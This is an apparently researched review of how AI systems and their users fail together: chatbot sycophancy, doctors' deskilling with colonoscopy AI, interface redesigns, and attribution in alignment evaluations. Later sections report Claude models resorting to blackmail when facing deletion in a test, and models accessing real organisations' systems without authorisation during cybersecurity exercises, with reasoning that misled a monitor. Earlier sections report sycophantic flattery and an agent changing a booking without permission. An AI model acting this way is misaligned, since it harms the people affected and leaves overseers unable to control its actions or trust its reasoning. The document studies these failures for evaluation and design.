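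Some people have come to hold wildly false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, such as that they have made a great discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this can happen even to a user who weighs evidence perfectly. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot that is prevented from inventing facts can still mislead users with true ones. Warning users about sycophancy makes these spirals rarer but does not eliminate them. The model does not measure how often spirals happen in real conversations.

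*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes real conversations in which chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6%. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These logs are case reports, so they don't show what the same people would have believed if the chatbot had been more restrained or if they had never used one.

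Randomised trials can measure that difference, and the effects found so far are much milder. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale) and closer to preferring the AI's advice to that of friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not differ detectably.

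Most of these effects did not build up. The shift toward the AI's advice appeared early and stayed about the same, and participants' certainty after each conversation held steady or fell slightly. Only their feeling that the AI understood them grew over the three weeks. It grew in the neutral group too, but faster in the sycophantic one. However, the software erased the conversation after each session, so the AI could not take on a user's views from one session to the next, which may be how the most serious cases develop. Three weeks of assigned topics may also be too short a test to show a buildup, and a trial of this size could easily miss a rare but severe reaction.

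Single conversations can have effects too. In work by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict and more trusting of the AI. But in earlier work that the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026) build on, an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by using evidence to argue against them. The direction of the change therefore depends partly on how the AI is set up.

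Sycophancy also depends on the user. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Sycophancy is therefore a joint effect, both because it needs a user with an opinion and because users' preferences reward the company for keeping the model agreeable. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so what users like today can affect how the next model behaves.

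### When the person loses the skill to catch errors

A person who works with an AI every day may practise some skills less. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Some doctors now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

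The researchers compared only examinations without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other changes that winter could also explain the fall, as with any before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months,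 and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen when an unusually good period ends.

The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the result barely changed after an adjustment for age and sex. This partly answers the objection about patients. But even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, and the reason is unclear. Their skill may have fallen by more than the software could make up for, or heavier workloads or different patients may have lowered detection in every examination, with or without the software.

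In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the software | With it | After its removal | Adjusted odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
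|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 would mean that the doctors found growths less often after the software was removed. Neither group changed significantly. Both intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate (0.69), but that estimate has a wide interval (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, and the trial had no group that never used the software. The less experienced doctors were still learning over an average of about two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found no decline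 in work without AI, but it took place at one centre and the team included developers of the software.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors still used the software on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, proposes another possibility, that doctors who get reliable help with one task turn their attention to others. Neither study measured how well doctors notice when the software is wrong, which is the skill that matters most for interaction errors. A doctor's detection rate without AI is only a rough substitute for that measure. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues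 describe their own study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

### What belongs to the model and what to the pairing

The tendency to echo is largely a trait of the model. Lopez and colleagues measured it with fixed messages and no live user, and found large differences between models. But echoing causes harm only when the user is wrong and takes the repetition as support. The configuration also matters. Misleading input lowered GPT-5's rate of listing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure eliminated the drop. Those failures were therefore interaction errors by the three-question test, even if echoing is also a fault in the model.

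A developer can measure a and a psychologist can measure b, but whether the loop grows depends on both. A model with a = 1.5 is stable with a user who takes on half of its shift (r = 0.75) but unstable with one who takes on 80% (r = 1.2). Test results from cautious users therefore can't establish that the same model is safe for everyone.

Loss of skill occurs in the person but depends on how they use the model. A better model could make it worse, since people have less reason to practise when the AI is nearly always right.

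### What a test over several weeks needs

Some of these studies used repeated measurements, a group without AI or a period after the AI's removal. A convincing test needs all three.

1. *Measure the same people repeatedly.* Start before they first use the AI, so that each person's later results have a baseline. Keep the timing the same for everyone. *Just the Facts* warns that explaining a belief can itself prompt people to reconsider it, so a rating taken after the explanation may give a different baseline from one taken before.
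2. *Assign some people at random to work without the AI.* Suppose doctors with the AI go from finding adenomas in 28% of patients to 22% when working unaided, while doctors who never had it go from 28% to 24% over the same months. Something that affected everyone accounts for 4 of the 6 points, and the AI for only 2.
3. *Remove the AI for some sessions.* Do this during the period of use, to learn what would happen if the system failed for a day, and again some weeks after the end, to learn whether any loss lasts. Too many sessions without the AI would give people the practice that prevents the loss, so one group should have them only at the beginning and end.
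4. *Plant wrong answers early and late.* If people catch fewer of them in the last week than in the first, and the errors are equally hard to spot, their checking has got worse.
5. *Keep the model and its memory settings fixed.* If the product normally remembers past conversations, the test version should too. A further group whose conversations the software erases would show how much of any growth depends on that memory.

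Simulated users can't replace real ones in such a test, because a model playing a doctor has no skill to lose between sessions. Recruiting enough real participants can be very difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, and a simple comparison needs around 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Few hospitals could recruit that many specialists. Taking many measurements from each person helps, as does a crossover trial, in which everyone works both with and without the AI in random order. But if a loss of skill lasts, people who use the AI first will carry it into the period without it, so researchers also have to compare the two orders.

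## Changing the design while keeping the model fixed

The third question of the three-question test is whether a different arrangement would have prevented the failure. Repeated measurements can show that people do worse over time with an AI system, but they can't answer this question. The most direct way to answer it is an experiment in which researchers keep the model and the kind of user the same, change the interface, workflow or permissions, and see whether the failure becomes rarer. If it does, and the new arrangement is realistic, the failures it prevented were interaction errors.

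### One airline booking, three arrangements

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. In one task, a customer wants to move a business-class booking to the cheapest flights a day later. The customer wants economy but does not say so at first.

| Arrangement | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Kept business class and changed the booking without permission | Failed |
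| Equal partnership | Asked which cabin and flights the customer wanted, checked its choice with the customer, and asked permission before making the change | Succeeded |
| More human involvement | Asked three questions, sought comments twice, and asked permission even to read the booking | Succeeded, with 50% more turns |

The same model got the booking right once it could ask the customer, so the failure was an interaction error. Faulting the agent for not asking would be unfair, because under full automation the software gave it no way to contact the customer, but it could still have left the booking alone.

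All the customers were simulated. GPT-4.1 played them in all the main experiments, and simulated users tend to volunteer more than real people do. When Wu and colleagues tried three other models as the customer on 60 tasks, partnership still raised the agent's success rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model, but real customers might not have helped as much.

The example also makes partnership look better than the airline results as a whole do. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 5 of 31 airline tasks succeeded under full automation and only 3 in partnership. The published rates imply that two tasks succeeded only in partnership and four only under full automation. Average partial credit rose from 46% to 57%, and with so few tasks the drop in complete successes could be chance. Across all six kinds of task, GPT-4.1's average success rate was 16.9 percentage points higher in partnership.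 The largest gain was in research planning, where successes rose from 4 of 30 to 20 of 30.

On the 145 coding and research tasks, Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which the simulated person took more initiative. The person volunteered prepared information at a fixed point, and the agent was instructed to give such input high priority. Successes rose from 80 in the equal partnership to 94, with 27 tasks changing from failure to success and 13 (six in coding and seven in research) from success to failure.

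An AI judge examined the 13 broken tasks and concluded that the person had intervened too early in seven and had given redundant or distracting input in the other six. It attributed none to an unrelated failure by the agent. That is hard to believe, because the researchers ran each task only once per arrangement, and an agent can fail on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. Running the equal partnership twice would have shown how many tasks succeed the first time and fail the second under the same arrangement.

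The result was clearer for the 35 tasks in which the agent had to get approval before certain actions, such as changing a booking. The agent avoided unauthorised actions in 51% of these tasks when the person could only answer questions, and in 54% when the person could only comment on its work. This rose to 100% when the person could approve or block actions, and was 97% when the person could do all three. Designers therefore can't rely on conversation to replace an approval step.

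These experiments also show why the kind of user has to stay the same when comparing interfaces. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person one of three personalities and kept the task, permissions and private information unchanged. The success rate differed by up to 33 points on research tasks and 63 points in bargaining. An interface that happened to get the more cooperative users could have looked far better than it was.

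### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied when 70 US physicians used AI. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 first answered without AI, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise. The system could then produce a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

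| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | not reported separately |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second. Some of their improvement to 82% may therefore come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

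After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That result is less certain than its interval suggests, because the analysis seems to have treated cases from the same physician as if they came from different physicians.

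A more basic problem with concluding that the AI should go first is that the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so any order that made physicians copy it more often would have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the order that works better when the advice is good could be worse when it is wrong.

Letting the physician go first also had a drawback, because the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of 58 encounters, the researchers checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of encounters when the AI had received the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the gap is very large.

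A different workflow could avoid both problems. The software could send the case to the model without the physician's answers, so that the model can't echo them. It could then hold back the model's reply until the physician has committed to a diagnosis, so that the physician can't copy it, and then compare the two.

Everett and colleagues make a stronger claim about the design as a whole. They attribute the gain in physicians' scores in their new trial to customising the system for collaboration, because an ordinary chatbot barely raised scores in the 2024 trial described earlier. The new trial used the same cases and scoring scheme, and both the physicians without AI and the AI alone scored about the same as before.

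This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned physicians to the old system or the new one. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial. A facilitator in the new trial also showed participants how to paste the whole case into the system. If physicians in the earlier trial had typed in only parts of each case, that demonstration might account for much of the improvement. It would still be a change of workflow, but far cheaper than a custom system.

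### Alerts that clinicians left unresolved

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, changed how its staff used an AI tool during ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check their electronic notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

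An earlier version ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran in the background whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Testing exposed faults that had little to do with the model's medical knowledge. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another version, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of unfinished notes, which produced more red alerts. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

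Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. For the others, the software generated the same alerts without displaying them, which made it possible to count how often a visit's last check was still red in both groups. During the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who did not, at 35% to 40%. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

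From March 2025, Penda supported the clinicians by having skilled users of the tool coach their colleagues, having managers track unresolved alerts, and giving each clinician a personal rate and a ranking against other staff. The share of visits left in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the notes for errors.

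| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month (95% interval) | Reduction with the tool, after active support began (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues treat the contrast between the two periods as evidence for active support, but this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Judging by the published intervals, a gap as large as the one for treatment errors would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool's true effect had not changed. The difference for investigations was in the opposite direction.

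During the first month, Penda also revised the prompts and the alert thresholds, and fixed a fault that had delayed the tool's responses in busy clinics. Early on, red alerts were not reliably visible. In that period, the tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check for an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The infant died, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

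The fall in unresolved alerts is more convincing than the change in error rates, because the clinicians without the tool worked through the same weeks and their rate stayed the same. Since the model didn't change either, many of the unheeded alerts were probably interaction errors. But coaching, ranking, faster software and practice all came within a few weeks, and the study cannot separate their effects. To do so, Penda would have had to repair the software first, then offer coaching to a random half of the clinicians who used it.

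The physicians who counted errors saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so better notes might have looked like better care. A later randomised trial of the tool followed 9,691 patients to find out whether they recovered (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The tool still ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

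The notes were again better with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit. The trial compared the tool with no tool, so it provides evidence about the tool's value to patients but cannot show whether active support made a difference.

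### Reminders, colours and other cues

A simpler redesign leaves the workflow alone and changes what the screen displays beside the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians accepted planted errors. Qazi and colleagues then tested possible remedies in a 2026 trial, in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 either with or without reminders of its accuracy and colours indicating confidence.

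This design isolates the effect of the display, because everyone has the same model. Physicians got both cues or neither, so the design cannot separate the effects of the two. A general reminder can at best correct how often physicians follow the AI. A colour that varies from answer to answer could help them choose when to follow it, but only if the model is right more often when the colour indicates high confidence. If scores rise on cases with wrong advice and fall on the others, physicians may have become more suspicious of the AI in general.

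Something like this happened in an experiment with 400 people, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). The participants answered law school logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The experimenters tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately. In the terms used earlier, people followed the AI less, but their discrimination loss remained. Some participants also became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

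Cues tied to a particular answer look more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. This would not help when a model gives a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

Another approach is to adapt the display to the user. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons for a different answer when trust was high. Under-reliance among people with low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance among people with high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. A single warning for everyone would probably not have achieved both. The method depends on knowing how much a person trusts the assistant at that moment, which designers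 of an ordinary product would have to estimate or ask users about.

### Dividing the effect between model and interface

Confidence colours are an example of an interface change whose value depends on the model. When a hospital replaces both, it may want to know how much of the improvement came from each. Suppose it randomly assigns comparable doctors to an old or a new model and to an old or a new interface, and finds these error rates:

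| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 12% |
| New model | 18% | 6% |

Changing both the model and the interface removes 14 points of error. The share attributed to each depends on which one we assume the hospital changes first.

| Order | Effect of the model | Effect of the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 20 − 18 = 2 points | 18 − 6 = 12 points |
| Interface first | 12 − 6 = 6 points | 20 − 12 = 8 points |
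| Average | 4 points | 10 points |

Neither order is more correct than the other. Averaging over both orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, gives 4 points to the model and 10 to the interface. The interface's share is 71% of the 14 points, but reporting that it caused 71% of the problem could be misleading.

That percentage depends on the convention of splitting joint effects equally. The new model alone removes 2 points and the new interface alone removes 8, for a total of 10. The other 4 points disappear only when the hospital changes both, perhaps because the new interface displays the model's confidence and only the new model's confidence is informative. The average credits each change with half of these 4 points, although neither could have removed any of them alone.

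It also hides information the hospital needs for its next decision. All three sets of results below give an average of 4 points for the model and 10 for the interface.

| | Neither changed | Model only | Interface only | Both | Further gain from the new model after the new interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changes help each other | 20% | 18% | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| The changes work separately | 20% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
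| The changes fix many of the same errors | 20% | 13% | 7% | 6% | 1 point |

A hospital that has already paid for the interface might well buy the new model if it would lower the error rate by 6 points, but not if it would lower it by only 1. The hospital can tell which reduction to expect from the four error rates, but not from the 71% share. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates, with the number of cases each is based on.

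They should also publish how many tasks each change fixed and how many it broke, if they can run the same tasks under each arrangement. A fall in the failure rate from 20% to 12% could mean that 8 failures in 100 tasks disappeared, or that 15 disappeared and 7 new ones appeared. These two cases would call for different repairs, as the 13 broken tasks in HAS-Bench illustrate.

Estimating how the changes combine takes far more data than estimating the average effect of one. With the rates in the example, about 90 independent cases in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the interface's average effect of 10 points. The same chance of detecting the extra 4 points from the combination would require about 2,300 cases in each group. Failing to find such an effect in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

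The HAS-Bench coding results are a real example of such a table. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, completed 1.7% of the tasks both under full automation and in partnership. GPT-4.1 completed 39.1% under full automation and 52.2% in partnership, a gain of about 13 percentage points. Someone who had tested only Llama would have concluded that partnership made no difference, when in fact the model was too weak to use the help.

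The four rates also can't show whether a component was faulty, because the old model might have fallen below its specification even if replacing it removed only 2 points.

### What redesigns cost

Additional checks take time. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, so preventing each one took roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time, although the tool also prevented errors in diagnosis and history-taking during that time. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes with or without the tool, which suggests that the delay was avoidable or that the two studies measured visits differently. Where patients queue all day, three extra minutes per visit can mean that some patients are not seen.

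Speed was also part of the reason Penda chose GPT-4o. Slower reasoning models were better at difficult medical questions but would have given feedback too late to act on. A more capable model can therefore make a system worse if it answers too slowly for the workflow.

People may also ignore the new warnings. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alerts, but they followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 716 cases.

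More warnings would probably not have helped. In early testing, Penda's tool issued red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that clinicians in a busy clinic could not always fill. Penda raised the threshold for red alerts, accepting some incomplete histories so that staff would keep reading the alerts and notice missing vital signs. Unhelpful alerts give clinicians a reason to dismiss later ones, and one clinician complained that the tool still flagged injections after the notes had explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

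*Is That Clear?* (2026) also notes that designs which encourage deliberation can reduce over-reliance but that users rate them less favourably. A company that chooses between interfaces by user satisfaction may therefore discard the safer one. High satisfaction also does not show that a tool always helps. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 95% of physicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, although their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of the cases where they consulted the AI second.

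Finally, a disclaimer that makes people doubt wrong advice can also make them reject correct advice, while pressure to follow advice can make them more likely to accept both. Penda ranked clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved. This gave them a reason to take good alerts seriously, but also to comply with bad ones or reword a note until the alert went away. The experts in the later trial judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and in those cases a clinician who left the alert red may have been the patient's last safeguard.

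## Attributing failures in alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how capable it is. Alignment evaluations usually do the opposite of the redesign experiments, which kept the same model and changed its surroundings. The evaluator sets the instructions, the user's messages and the model's permissions in advance, uses the same ones for every model, and counts how often each model misbehaves. This makes comparisons between models fair. But because only the model varies, the results cannot show whether a different setup would have prevented a failure, and the failure counts against the model.

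One scenario tests whether a model that faces deletion will blackmail someone. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail 86% of the time. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%, which is still alarming and which the instruction cannot explain. An evaluator who ran only the version with the instruction would have attributed the whole 86% to the model.

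Wang and colleagues, who studied 695 incidents involving AI agents, criticise agent safety benchmarks for the same reason. The tests keep fixed what a user can see, stop or undo. People are also largely absent from the tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people take part in safety tests, they mostly judge the model's output. Google, for example, asked experts whether its models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This shows what the models know, but not how much more harm a person could do with the models' help.

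### Tests that include people

The US standards agency NIST listed "Human-AI Configuration" as one of twelve risks in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks. The category covers arrangements that lead people to treat an AI system as human, distrust it without good reason, rely on it too much, or become emotionally attached to it. Organisations can use the category to record such problems, but it does not measure them. It mainly concerns how people respond to the system, whereas failures can also come from how the system is set up. For example, an agent whose access is too broad can delete a database even if nobody trusts it too much.

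NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) takes measurements by testing the same application in three ways. In *model testing*, the application receives a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it for an ordinary purpose. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan trips.

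Annotators labelled problems in 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined these into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The full report (NIST, 2025) gives example scores for three applications. The last row below shows the field scores recalculated from only the five measures that model testing also used.

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
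|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, same five measures | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. Most of the TV guide's apparently much higher risk with ordinary users than with fixed prompts disappears in the last row. The original field score also included the testers' own ratings and some extra labels, which model testing did not have. The other two differences remain. Fixed prompts made the trip planner look safer than it was in ordinary use and the meal planner look more dangerous. The meal planner may have looked more dangerous because its prompts included unusual requests, such as hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

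ARIA can therefore show that a failure depends on who is using an application and what they ask. It cannot show whether a different interface would have prevented the failure, because the application stays the same in all three tests. The annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. In 111 of the 741 judgements they made before calibration, they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. NIST did not design ARIA for oversight or certification, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*.

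ImpactBench, released in October 2026, tests models in whole conversations with simulated users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes something a model should or should not do for a person's wellbeing. For example, a model should guide a student's reasoning rather than do the student's task without any teaching. An AI model played a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another AI model judged the transcript. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, three for each combination of model, metric and age group.

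The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. The simulated users put pressure on the models, so the second figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary chats are harmful. The AI judge's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That may be good enough for comparing averages, but a developer investigating a single failure would have to allow for a one-in-six chance that the experts would disagree with the judge.

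Despite its name, ImpactBench measures models' behavior rather than its effects on people. As is usual in such evaluations, its failures are also hard to attribute. A model fails if it writes a simulated student's essay, although a school could have instructed the same model to give only hints. The study varied the user's age but did not test whether such instructions would have changed the result.

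### The dispute over Anthropic's test incidents

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide how far to blame its Claude models for a series of incidents in which they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises required a model to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, gave the models access to the real internet.

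Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a test. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, reported a fourth incident, and called the models' behaviour misaligned.

There is a good case for the first judgement. The prompts gave the models false information about internet access, and none of them identified the systems that were part of the exercise. Realistic details are normal in such exercises, so a system that looks real may still be part of one. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environment had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise reported that the cause "was not a model deciding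 to break out".

The fourth incident supports this view most strongly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised that it could not finish, and tried to end the exercise. The command to end it did not work because of another mistake in the set-up, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

To find out what caused the behaviour, Anthropic resumed the other three incidents many times from various points and changed the models' inputs.

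| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real system in 69% of reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only to read |
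| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | More signs that the systems were real | No significant change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted systems, just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
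| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

A better configuration would clearly have helped, but the reruns also suggest that the models were partly at fault. In reruns of one point in the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time without extra signs of a real system and 88% of the time with them. It went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. Mythos 5 was evidently able to interpret the evidence correctly, since separate copies, shown each piece by itself, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, however, the model's reasoning did so for only 1% of its actions.

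Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic paused the incident and asked, the model answered in 89% of cases that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given this permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. One could reasonably expect the model to have considered this before acting.

Anthropic also tried other models at the same points. Mythos 5 declined to take the next harmful step in about 23% of reruns of its own incident, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always declined. But in the incident involving the internal research model, Opus 5 almost never declined. Whether another model would have prevented the outcome therefore depends on the incident. The comparison is rough because the other models continued from actions a different model had taken, and for only one turn.

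Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A mistaken internet connection therefore cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

### Why the judgement changed

In September, Anthropic concluded that the configuration error was the immediate cause of the incidents but had also exposed a failure in the models. It identified *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own.

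The July account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that reasoning. The same reasoning misled one of its automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was visible and about 50% when it was hidden. A human investigator who starts with the model's explanation may be misled too.

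The reruns also weakened one reason for optimism in the July account. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic resumed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original run had made it look more cautious than it usually was.

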